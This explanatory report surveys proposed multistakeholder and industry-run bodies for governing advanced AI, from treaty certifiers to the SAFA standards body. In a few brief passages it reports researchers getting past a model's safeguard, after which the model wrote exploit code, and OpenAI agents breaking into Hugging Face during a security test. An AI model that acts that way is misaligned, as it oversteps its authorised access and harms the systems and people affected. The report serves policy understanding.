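# Multistakeholder self-governing bodies for AI: designs, precedents and failure modes

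## What is a self-governing multistakeholder body, and what would one do for AI?

A multistakeholder body is an organisation in which companies, civil-society groups, experts and often governments share decisions, instead of states deciding alone. Such bodies already certify timber and coordinate the internet's domain names. Under several proposals, a body of this type would set and enforce rules for advanced AI. The largest developers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also preparing their own standards body, with the reported working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

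Three tasks recur in the proposals: overseeing large concentrations of computing power, running a system of audits and certificates, and deciding who pays when AI does harm. All three were among the seven longer-term measures listed in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology. The letter, which had 27,565 signatures by early May, also called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, which they did not do. Nine days after the letter, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said the longer-term measures would take more than six months.

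The letter's signatories put new public regulators first on their list and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", so they were not asking for self-government. Giving the same tasks to a body that the companies help to run is a separate idea that has to be justified separately.

### The three tasks in practice

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI models. The total for a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. To do so, it needs a large compute pool, which is a concentration of AI chips, usually in one or a few data centres, big enough to train such a model. In *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy brief that followed the letter in April, the Future of Life Institute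 argued for tracking these pools. It said that total compute is a fair proxy for how powerful a system will be, and is easier to measure than talent, data or algorithms.

Suppose a start-up rents twenty thousand chips from a cloud company for three months. Under the brief's scheme, the cloud company would have to identify the customer, the start-up would have to complete a risk assessment before getting the chips, and a government would monitor the data centre's activity. The brief also proposed chip firmware that could alert a regulator to a large unauthorised run.

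In an audit, an outside party examines whether a developer or model meets a stated standard. Certification is a formal statement, based on an audit, that it does. Accreditation is a check by another body that the auditor is competent and independent. Suppose a developer says its new model will not help anyone culture a dangerous virus. An accredited auditor gets access to the model, spends some weeks trying to extract that help, and compares the results with the standard. The institute wanted such certificates to be compulsory before the release of high-risk systems, and available only to developers that had reduced the risks and disclosed those that remained. Some proposals give this work to an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor that a government licenses to verify a developer's risk management.

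Liability rules determine who pays after an AI system causes harm. Suppose a travel agency connects an AI model to its booking system, the model sends a family's money to a hotel that does not exist, and the agency and the developer blame each other. The institute's brief proposed strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems, so the family would not have to prove carelessness. It also proposed joint and several liability where the developer had authorised the deployment, so the family could collect the whole sum from either company. A private body might handle claims itself, or its certificate might earn the developer a safe harbour, which is full or partial legal protection for a company that has met a stated standard.

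### Three kinds of body, and where they overlap

An intergovernmental body has states as its members and gets its powers from a treaty or another decision of states. One example is the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, although it also admits companies to its technical work. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body, run or funded by an industry, that makes and enforces rules for its members, with or without oversight by a public regulator. A well-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which disciplines American stockbrokers under federal supervision.

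*Multistakeholderism* (Raymond and DeNardis, 2015) gives the standard academic definition of multistakeholder governance. Two or more classes of actors must take part in governing something that they regard as a public matter, with authority spread over several centres and procedural rules that fix who may do what. The paper counts four classes (states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society), so there are eleven possible combinations: six of two classes, four of three and one of all four.

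Four of those eleven contain no firms. A multistakeholder body can therefore be wholly independent of industry, like the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members are governments, public agencies and non-governmental organisations. An association made up only of firms is not multistakeholder, however many firms join, but it can still be an SRO, since an SRO needs no outsiders. AI already has bodies with each kind of membership, and *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) lists examples of both. The Partnership on AI joins technology companies with civil-society groups, while the Frontier Model Forum consists only of leading developers. The Forum has the membership of a closed SRO but not the powers, because it works out good practice without enforcing it.

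The word "multistakeholder" is newer than its users tend to suppose. In a keynote published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller said that the founders of the internet's own institutions never used the term and talked instead about "privatization". In the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the network's technical standards, participants spoke for themselves and represented no stakeholder group. Nor was the term used at the founding of ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, the non-profit that coordinates domain names and number resources. By Mueller's account, the internet community took the label from United Nations summits between 2002 and 2005, when governments were challenging ICANN's right to exist and a softer word was useful.

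He concludes that the label is empty and hides what mattered, the transfer of authority from states to non-state institutions. A reply on CircleID objects that meanings change and that the term is now a staple of international governance. Raymond and DeNardis had already considered dismissing it as a buzzword but decided against it, reasoning that wide variation means several types exist. Both sides can be right. The category is real enough to study, but a reader learns very little about a particular body from knowing that it belongs, because a company can consult many people and still decide alone.

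### Where a private body gets its authority

The best measure of a private body's power over its members is what a member would lose by leaving, because the body lacks a state's power to fine a company or close it down.

The simplest source of authority is a contract. Members sign an agreement that a court will enforce while it runs. A member that leaves loses whatever the agreement gave it, such as access to shared test results or a seat on a committee, and may owe damages if it leaves early. After the notice period the agreement no longer binds it, so a body that offers only small benefits has little authority over its members.

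A chokepoint is something that firms need in order to operate and that the body, or an ally of it, can withhold, so a member that leaves can no longer do business. ICANN's contracts are strong because a company that runs a top-level domain needs its entry in the one central directory that the whole internet consults. Milton Mueller said he laughs at calls for global AI governance because AI has no such directory and its developers have no shared interest in one. The nearest candidate for a chokepoint in AI is the supply of advanced chips, which the Future of Life Institute described in its brief as highly centralised. But manufacturers and cloud companies own the chips, and governments license their export, so a self-governing body would need one of those parties on its side.

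Delegation by statute means that a legislature gives a private body's decisions legal effect. The European Union's AI Act does a version of this. Private European standards organisations write the detailed technical standards, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. A company that doesn't follow them must show compliance some other way. Where a statute makes membership a condition of doing business, a company that leaves the body must close. Mueller and Yoo note that even without a statute, a court may treat adherence to an accepted standard as evidence, though never conclusive evidence, that a company acted reasonably.

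The remaining incentives for a company to stay in such a body are its reputation and demand from buyers. A timber company that leaves the Forest Stewardship Council loses the right to use its label, and so loses the retailers that require one. Mueller and Yoo imagine AI companies leaving a mixed standards body to form a laxer one of their own, while academics and civil society stay behind and write stricter rules. In this scenario, the companies that left would face a public backlash, and perhaps legislation. Such pressure works where customers can see the difference and care about it, but it is weaker when the risk falls on people who never bought the product.

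### The case for such a body

Mueller and Yoo make the fullest argument for self-governing multistakeholder bodies. They call it a "second-best" argument because every real institution has faults, so the fair comparison is with regulators as they are. However, Mueller and Yoo mostly compare these bodies with ordinary government regulation, which leaves out the mixed designs that many AI proposals favour.

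Their first argument is about expertise. The people who build frontier systems have seen them fail and have tried to fix them, while regulators learn about new developments late. Governments cannot easily hire such experts, because private salaries for new AI PhDs reached $800,000, according to a report from early 2024. A few generalists would not be enough to cover medicine, driving and finance.

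A private body should be able to respond to new technology faster than a legislature, because it can convene a group without waiting for legal authority and revise a standard (or a compute threshold) without a new law. European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act around systems with a single purpose, then had to rework the draft after ChatGPT passed a hundred million users within two months of its release. In practice, standards bodies are often slow too, because they rely on consultation to get outsiders to accept the result. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, left the IETF's process in the mid-1990s out of frustration with its pace and set up a separate consortium. Setting standards before they have been tested is also risky. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization planned a complete network architecture in advance, with the support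 of many governments, and lost to the IETF's protocols, which engineers had tested in use. This is a difficulty for AI safety, where a rule may need to be in place before anyone has practical experience of the harm.

A self-governing body can also work across borders. A statute generally applies only within the country that passed it, whereas companies anywhere can adopt a standard and build one system to meet it. International talks on privacy and data flows have stalled for years, and Mueller and Yoo see little reason to expect better of talks on AI. They also concede that AI needs global uniformity much less than the internet does, because two models can follow different rules in two countries and both will work. This weakens the case for any single body, private or public.

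### The case against

The most serious objection is conflict of interest, which arises from the same expertise that justifies including developers. Because they know the most about their models, they are also best placed to write a technical-looking rule that suits them or raises costs for smaller rivals. Outsiders may not be able to recognise such a rule. Large companies also employ full-time standards staff, while a charity with two staff cannot read every draft. The result is usually called capture, in which a rule-making body is steered by the parties it is meant to govern or by one group of stakeholders.

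Giving civil society seats on a self-governing body does not ensure that it can block a proposal. Mueller and Yoo describe a body in which civil society makes up 15 percent of participants and most of that group objects to a proposal. If nearly all of the other 85 percent agree, and have made a genuine effort to meet the objections, the body can still declare a consensus. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each class of stakeholder instead. They also point out that industry can capture regulators: one study they cite found that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that public agencies are free of industry influence, but companies have more direct power in a self-governing body, because they vote on its decisions instead of having to lobby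 the people who make them.

Weak sanctions are the next difficulty. CIVICUS's *Multistakeholderism*, from a global alliance of civil-society organisations, stresses that participation is voluntary and that a company can leave whenever it dislikes the work. The developer that would lose most by obeying a safety rule has the most reason to leave. Mueller and Yoo answer that the threat of legislation pushes firms to comply, as do existing laws on negligence and discrimination. Yet they also recommend private standards partly because the current US administration is hostile to regulatory agencies, and a threat of regulation has little effect when companies doubt that anyone will carry it out.

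The last objection is that nobody elected the people who set a body's standards, and the public cannot vote them out. This objection would stand even if the body were honest and its sanctions strong, because a benchmark for bias contains a judgement about how much discrimination to tolerate, and a safety standard contains one about how much danger the public should bear. Civil-society seats broaden the range of opinion, but the people who hold them have no mandate from those they are supposed to speak for. Supporters can answer that an unelected body with open procedures is better than a company deciding in private, which is often the real alternative. That is a reason to have the body, but not to give it the final word.

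Research offers limited help in weighing these arguments. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2019) reviewed two decades of literature and found few comparisons across cases and issues, and few large-sample studies. The Transnational Institute's *Multi-stakeholderism*, a critical account, notes that the bodies that certify forests and fisheries, fund the fight against AIDS and keep conflict diamonds off the market differ in their membership, decision-making rules and degree of success.

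### Four questions to put to any design

Since the label settles so little, it is better to ask the same things of every proposal.

- Who decides? The answer lies in the voting rules and the power to appoint the board, more than in the list of participants. It matters whether one group can outvote the rest, and whether any group can block.
- Who pays? A body that lives on its members' fees has a reason to keep them, and an auditor whose client chooses and pays it has a reason to be lenient. Money also determines which outsiders can afford to attend.
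- What can the body withhold? This may be a contract, chips, legal protection or a label that buyers want. If a developer can leave and carry on as before, the rules are advice.
- Who can overrule it? A court, a regulator or a legislature may be able to reverse a decision, or a government may be able to take the body's powers away. Members may also have kept a veto for themselves.

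## Which international bodies have been proposed, and how would they work?

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, collects 49 proposals for new international bodies and sorts them by function into seven models. Its definition of an institution covers treaty organisations, treaty secretariats and informal groups of states such as the G7, so most of the proposals depend on governments to some degree. The main proposals and the existing bodies fit the models roughly as follows.

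- Scientific consensus-building: experts assess the evidence for governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The United Nations set up a panel of this type for AI.
- Political consensus-building and norm-setting: governments meet to agree on aims. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Paris call of November 2026 belong here.
- Coordination of policy and regulation: a body brings national rules into line with each other. This is the first task of the proposed Advanced AI Governance Organization.
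- Enforcement of standards or restrictions: a body checks compliance, and failure has a cost. The proposed International AI Organization is the clearest case.
- Stabilisation and emergency response: a body acts in a crisis. Judit Bayer's proposal includes a unit for this.
- International joint research: countries share a laboratory, as European states do for particle physics at CERN.
- Distribution of benefits or access: a body obtains technology for countries that lack it, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does.

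Instead of creating a new body, governments can rely on one large country's law to influence other countries, apply existing international law to AI, or give existing organisations more to do. According to the review, states have increasingly preferred the last two options, and American policy has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements. Anyone proposing a new organisation therefore has to explain why states would join it.

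### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states and leave each state's own regulator to inspect companies. The IAIO would cover civilian AI, but not systems that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services.

1. The IAIO and national regulators agree on minimum standards. In one version, every state must license the training and release of frontier models above a compute threshold (10²⁴ FLOP is the example given), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A licensed data centre may not supply an unlicensed company.
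2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its regulator inspects companies and punishes breaches.
3. The IAIO inspects the state. It checks whether the law matches the standards and whether the regulator is able to enforce it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that assesses controls on money laundering, already judges states on 11 outcomes as well as on their laws.
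4. A state that passes receives a certificate.
5. Participating states refuse goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. They can also stop exporting chips and models to those states.

Suppose a manufacturer in a country without an AI regulator makes a hospital scanner whose software relies on a model that a local company trained. The manufacturer wants to sell it in Germany, which has adopted the import rule. Germany asks where the model was trained and refuses to import the scanner.

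The manufacturer might replace the local model with one from a certified country. Whether that works depends on details that Trager and colleagues do not specify clearly. In one place they ask only that the AI come from a certified jurisdiction, so the scanner would pass. In another they want supply chains that involve only certified jurisdictions, so the scanner might fail because of where it was made. The export rule could also prevent a foreign developer from supplying the model.

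The country's remaining option is to seek certification, so it passes a licensing law and appoints a regulator. If it cannot afford a technical agency, it can ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly, while its own authorities still impose penalties. Once the IAIO certifies the country, Germany admits the scanner.

Civil aviation already has an arrangement like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO does not ground airlines itself, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short, and China and the European Union have related policies. Shipping works in much the same way. Ports can detain or turn away ships from states that fall below the standards of the International Maritime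 Organization.

AI is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. An aircraft has to land where officials can see it, but a customs officer cannot tell which model a scanner contains, and an importer could easily make a false declaration. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The import ban also puts no pressure on a country that sells nothing AI-related to the participating states, even if a company there is training a dangerous model. Only the export controls would affect such a country, and those depend on the countries that make chips.

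States are usually reluctant to enforce an agreement because punishing a violator also hurts the state that does it, so each would rather leave the job to others. Trager and colleagues offer a better answer by making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A state that stopped enforcing them would lose its own certificate, so enforcement would continue unless governments made an effort to end it. However, the scheme depends on a few large markets, and Trager and colleagues warn that if one left, others could follow.

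Under the proposal, the International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states, largely because of secrecy. An international inspector inside a leading laboratory could carry its methods to a rival country, so the home regulator would inspect the laboratory instead. Secrecy would still make it hard to set a sensible compute threshold, which depends on how efficient the newest algorithms are, because the companies that know may not want to share that information. The IAIO could accept a state's recommended standard without the technical explanation, but other states would then have less reason to trust the standard. The IAIO would also rely mostly on home regulators for information about companies. If the largest developer had captured its regulator, an audit of the country's laws and staffing might not reveal it.

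The IAIO's legal form is undecided. It could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit like ICANN, or a public-private partnership like Gavi, whose board includes companies and charities. Trager and colleagues want board seats for technical experts, civil society, and states with and without frontier AI. As a way to keep powerful states interested, they point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

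### A standard-setter whose powers are still open

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four institutions. The closest to a regulator is the Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set international standards and help countries apply them. It might also monitor compliance, either alone or with industry groups. Its members could be only states or a mix of stakeholders.

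In the mildest form of monitoring, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could instead audit states, as ICAO does, or detect and inspect large data centres, much as the IAEA monitors nuclear material. More intrusive monitoring would be harder to get states to agree to.

States would also need a reason to accept it. Ho and colleagues suggest that members might get access to AI technology or computing resources, or that other countries might restrict AI imports from states without a certificate. They add that many countries outside the FATF adopt its standards because they think doing so is in their own interest. That precedent is more encouraging for rules a country would want regardless of what others do than for a rule that slows its leading companies while their rivals carry on.

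The organisation would also have trouble keeping its rules up to date. International standard-setting is slow, and Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If the organisation regulated models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could reach the same capability two years later with 10²⁴ FLOP and fall outside the rule. Lowering the threshold would catch that developer, but also many smaller ones, and the organisation would need far more inspectors.

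Ho and colleagues conclude that it is unclear which procedures would make such a body both legitimate and effective, and they do not choose a voting system. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and another was an OpenAI contractor. These ties are relevant because the design leaves open industry's share of the monitoring, though they do not discredit the analysis.

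### An observatory that limits the role of companies

The Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023) takes a firmer line on industry. The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs wrote the framework with the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also publishes technical standards, and sent it to the UN's technology envoy. It has five parts:

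- a neutral technical organisation that identifies which laws, practices and standards have the widest acceptance;
- a Global AI Observatory that reports on AI systems as developers release them;
- a body with limited enforcement powers, perhaps within the UN system, that promotes compliance with global standards;
- a set of methods for assessing and certifying systems, which developers may not apply to their own products;
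- free software and hardware tools for checking safety and accountability.

The observatory is the most developed part of the proposal. It would keep four registries: harmful incidents; new and expected applications; the history of each system, including its tests and updates; and the origins of data, code and models. A health ministry that could not test a diagnostic system itself could look up how the system had performed elsewhere. The proposal also includes a "technology passport" to make assessments easier across borders, but gives few details of how one would work.

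Companies would provide tools and technical advice, but would have no final say over the rules, their enforcement or who receives the tools. In an accompanying paper, Geoff Mulgan and colleagues declare that the age of self-governance is over and point out that much important AI work is deliberately secret. An observatory that relied on voluntary reports would therefore have the least information about the most important systems. The Carnegie Council does not explain how limited enforcement powers would solve this, and it accepts that its framework leaves open how the institutions would stay neutral and settle disagreements.

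### A registry that controls access to models

Judit Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would give companies a formal share in decisions. States, companies, researchers and civil society would have equal representation, and the European Union would get the organisation started. The organisation's mandate would cover only catastrophic risks, such as the misuse of a frontier model or the failure of a highly autonomous one. Bayer excludes privacy, bias and market regulation because governments disagree about them too much.

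Bayer compares ICANN and its contracts with three other organisations. IEEE writes voluntary standards by consensus, the IAEA monitors states and can refer violations to the UN, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) has a binding system for settling disputes. She finds that flexible organisations tend to lack coercive power, while those that have it are often slow and political. The organisation she proposes would combine a short charter of principles with stricter regional agreements, technical working groups, and two crisis units able to meet within hours.

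Bayer's proposal would control access to AI models through the application programming interface (API), the connection through which one program sends requests to another. Many businesses use frontier models through APIs, which keep the model on the developer's machines and let the developer cut off a customer. Bayer proposes a central registry of APIs for high-risk models. A company that broke the principles could lose its registration or access keys, or appear on a public list of violators. She also wants ICANN to create a new internet domain, .aiapi, for registered services.

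Suppose a firm sells chemistry software that sends its questions to a frontier model, and the organisation finds that the software has been helping customers design toxins. The model's developer revokes the firm's access key, and the software stops working that day. This is quick and needs no treaty, but it depends on the developer acting. If the developer is the violator, the organisation has to persuade the developer's customers, or the cloud companies that host it, to stop dealing with it.

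The .aiapi domain would give less control over developers than it appears to, because an API works just as well at a .com address. A developer that left .aiapi would lose little besides the label, unless buyers insisted on it. Bayer wants to create the central directory that Mueller said AI lacks, but it would have force only after most developers and customers had agreed to use it. She acknowledges that companies could use unregistered APIs, copy a registered one or run models in private systems. The use of private systems is a serious gap for a body concerned with catastrophe, because neither a developer testing its most powerful model in-house nor someone who has stolen a copy needs a public API.

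Her protections against capture are more specific than those in the other three proposals. States could veto the basic standards but could not block technical enforcement, and companies would help regulate APIs but could not define risk categories on their own. Her proposal also includes rotating seats, public comment, independent review and a right of appeal. Only states would have a veto, so representation would be less equal than the headline suggests.

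### How the designs compare

| | Who decides? | Who pays? | What can it withhold? | Who can overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | A board with states, technical experts and civil society; legal form open | States that invest in founding it; later funding unclear | A certificate, and through states' laws access to markets and chips | States, which control their own trade laws |
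| Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | States, or a mixture of stakeholders | Left open | Possibly AI technology, computing resources or market access | States, by declining to adopt its standards |
| Observatory framework (Carnegie Council) | Neutral technical and UN-linked bodies; companies only advise | Left open | Certification and perhaps a "technology passport" | Governments, which keep the power to make law |
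| International AI Governance Organisation (Bayer) | States, companies, researchers and civil society, equally represented | Left open | API registration, access keys and a domain name | States, by vetoing basic standards; stakeholders can appeal |

Only Bayer's organisation is clearly self-governing, because companies would help make and enforce their own rules. The Advanced AI Governance Organization could become self-governing if it chose mixed membership. The IAIO depends on states for all its enforcement power, even if it is a private non-profit, and the Carnegie Council's framework rejects self-government outright. The design with the most credible sanction thus gives companies the least power.

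Funding gets the least attention in all four proposals. This is a serious omission because such a body would have to hire people able to test frontier models, and a shortage of public funds would push it towards fees or staff from the companies it oversees.

### One body or a network?

*International AI Institutions* describes a different, "decentralized but coordinated" approach, in which existing organisations each adapt to AI in their own field. Aviation regulators could deal with AI in aircraft, and medical regulators with AI in hospitals. This would not require negotiating a new treaty first, and a company that captured one body would not control the rest. In an essay included in the Carnegie Council's submission, Anja Kaspersen adds that some competition between regulators is useful because centralised control can stifle innovation.

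She also gives the main objection, that companies can engage in "forum shopping" by moving to wherever the rules are most lenient. A second difficulty is that a frontier model belongs to no single sector, so each regulator might assume that another was checking whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Mulgan and colleagues thought the greatest risk was a collection of unconnected efforts, none with enough support to matter. The UN's scientific panel has since found something close to that. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), the panel counted more than 40 governance frameworks and guidelines, which were inconsistent and rarely tested.

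Aviation suggests that a network can work if its members share a minimum standard. Trager and colleagues note that national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports do most of the direct work on air safety, rather than ICAO. But they all refer to ICAO's standards, which countries can use to judge when to distrust each other's oversight. AI regulators would need some equivalent, so a network still requires at least one central institution, though it could be small.

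### What exists in late 2026

The UN has created two institutions, neither of which is a regulator. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region, who serve three-year terms independently of governments and companies. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a fuller one for 2027. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* notes that the panel's role is scientific, although the panel's report calls for stronger independent evaluation and common standards.

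According to *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters summary in The Standard, the panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. This supports the IAIO's offer to monitor companies for states that cannot. The summary also reports the panel's finding that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. Any scheme without those two countries would therefore leave out the regulators with authority over most of the hardware.

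The second UN institution is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up by resolution. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), the meeting was for governments, technology companies, academics and civil society. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and Free Times' *UN AI Summit in Geneva Urges Global Guardrails* (2026) listed monitoring and enforcement among the things still to be built.

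The Paris call for AI safety and security went a step further, because companies signed it alongside governments. President Emmanuel Macron of France convened the meeting that produced it on 9 November 2026. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the first signatories:

- six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
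- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia;
- four civil-society organisations: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

BetaKit reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone were not among the first signatories either, though their leaders attended, as did the American treasury secretary. The call remains open to others. By the panel's figures, the six states host at most a tenth of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers. The signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, all American companies, extend the call's reach beyond those states.

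ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the commitments. Developers promised to disclose the capabilities and known risks of their advanced models, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and have a means of shutting them down. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. The signatories also agreed to develop a common framework for evaluations and to publish the non-sensitive results in one public repository. These promises concern two of the three tasks, audits and liability, but they don't create an auditor or settle a liability rule.

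There is also no penalty for breaking the commitments. The French presidency's statement included no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. A company that ignored them would risk embarrassment, and perhaps stricter laws in the countries that signed. The signatories did agree to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, and the British government intends to press for international standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, are preparing SAFA with Google, which did not sign.

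## What are the AI companies setting up themselves?

SAFA grew out of a proposal that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published on X in July 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic and the American government had clashed over a new model, Claude Fable 5. According to TechCentral, a South African news site, Amazon researchers had got past one of the model's safeguards. Fable 5 then found security flaws in some software and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Within days of the launch, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, put Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, under export controls. Anthropic argued that weaker rival models could do the same, but it had to switch off both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said followed no rules or protocol.

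### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis wanted a standards body to test the most powerful AI models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the stockbrokers' self-regulator. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the new body's board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. It would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception or harmful independent action.

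Companies would provide most of the money. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis said the body would have to attract leading researchers and pay for large-scale tests. It would therefore depend financially on the companies it tests. An independent majority on the board offers some protection, but how much depends on who appoints those members and whether the companies can cut the budget.

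At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers might, for example, try to make a model plan a cyberattack or design a pathogen. If they succeeded, the developer could fix the model, delay it, or release it anyway. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

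Hassabis told Axios that companies would want to take part because a test would mark them as important. That may attract a company that expects to pass, but it gives one that expects to fail much less reason to join. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that voluntary compliance produces only suggestions. He pointed to the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel committee on banking, whose standards worked because ignoring them carried penalties. Hassabis's compulsory phase would answer this objection, but a private body cannot close the American market by itself. The government would have to do that, and Hassabis set no date for it.

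His rules would apply to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed, with exemptions for start-ups and academic systems. He did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The problem is hardest with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numerical values a model learns in training). Anyone with the weights can run the model, so no authority can recall it after publication.

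The proposal would also have left in place the powers that Lutnick used in June, so a company could pass every test and still face an export order. Even so, the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, though Elon Musk of xAI called it only a good starting point for discussions.

### How the proposal became SAFA

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body based on Hassabis's idea. Most other details, including the name SAFA, the launch date, the list of tasks and the candidates for leadership, come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news outlet, for a report published on 24 September. Stan (2026) relays the report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* and states that The Next Web had not verified it. The plans may have changed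 since September.

By this account, the companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order to create one. Stan says it failed for lack of support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

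Hassabis had proposed a private body with government backing and a route to compulsory tests, whereas SAFA would begin without government oversight. SAFA's founders still cite FINRA as their model, but FINRA's members cannot simply ignore it, because a statute and a federal regulator back its authority.

According to 李, a working group has planned four tasks for SAFA:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
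- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specifying what companies must do to keep the voluntary safety promises they have already made;
- accrediting audit firms and individual auditors.

The rules on incidents would fill a gap in Hassabis's proposal, because a review before release does not cover incidents during testing. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of open-source AI software, during a security test. A common reporting rule could at least require a company to tell the others quickly. Making the existing promises more specific would also help, because a company can claim to have "adequate" safeguards until someone defines the word.

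The working group has discussed several people for chief executive or chair, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an investor. The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. 李 says some people on the list had not heard from the companies, and it was unclear who was still interested.

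The list would give SAFA connections in both political parties, but some candidates have potential conflicts of interest. Christiano would advise on standards for OpenAI while helping to oversee the foundation connected to it. Barnes might advise a body that accredits auditors while her organisation does the same kind of work. SAFA could manage both conflicts by having them stand aside from particular decisions. It would be harder to find advisers without such ties, because few people have tested frontier models and most of them have worked for or with the companies.

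SAFA's role in testing is also unsettled. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests some models, but members of the working group doubt that it has enough staff and money. Some want SAFA to run its own tests as well. A developer might then get different results from the two sets of tests, and would prefer to publicise the better ones. If SAFA only wrote the standards, it would need much less money but would depend on CAISI or private auditors to check whether companies had met them.

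Membership is also undecided. SAFA would set the benchmarks for which models count as frontier models and so need an evaluation. The working group does not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, though their models could qualify later.

The reports also do not describe any sanction. A company that left SAFA would lose some reputation, and perhaps access to shared work, but would keep its chips, its customers and its right to release models. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing safety association, told The Information that new bodies do not necessarily solve the problem, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create them to answer public concern. SAFA could show that it is more than a response to public concern by publishing a failed test or suspending one of its founders. The three companies hoped to launch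 it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### The commitment signed at the White House

Five days after the report on SAFA, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a separate agreement, which news reports call by two names. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump posted it online as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The latter name matches an executive order from the same day directing federal officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows.

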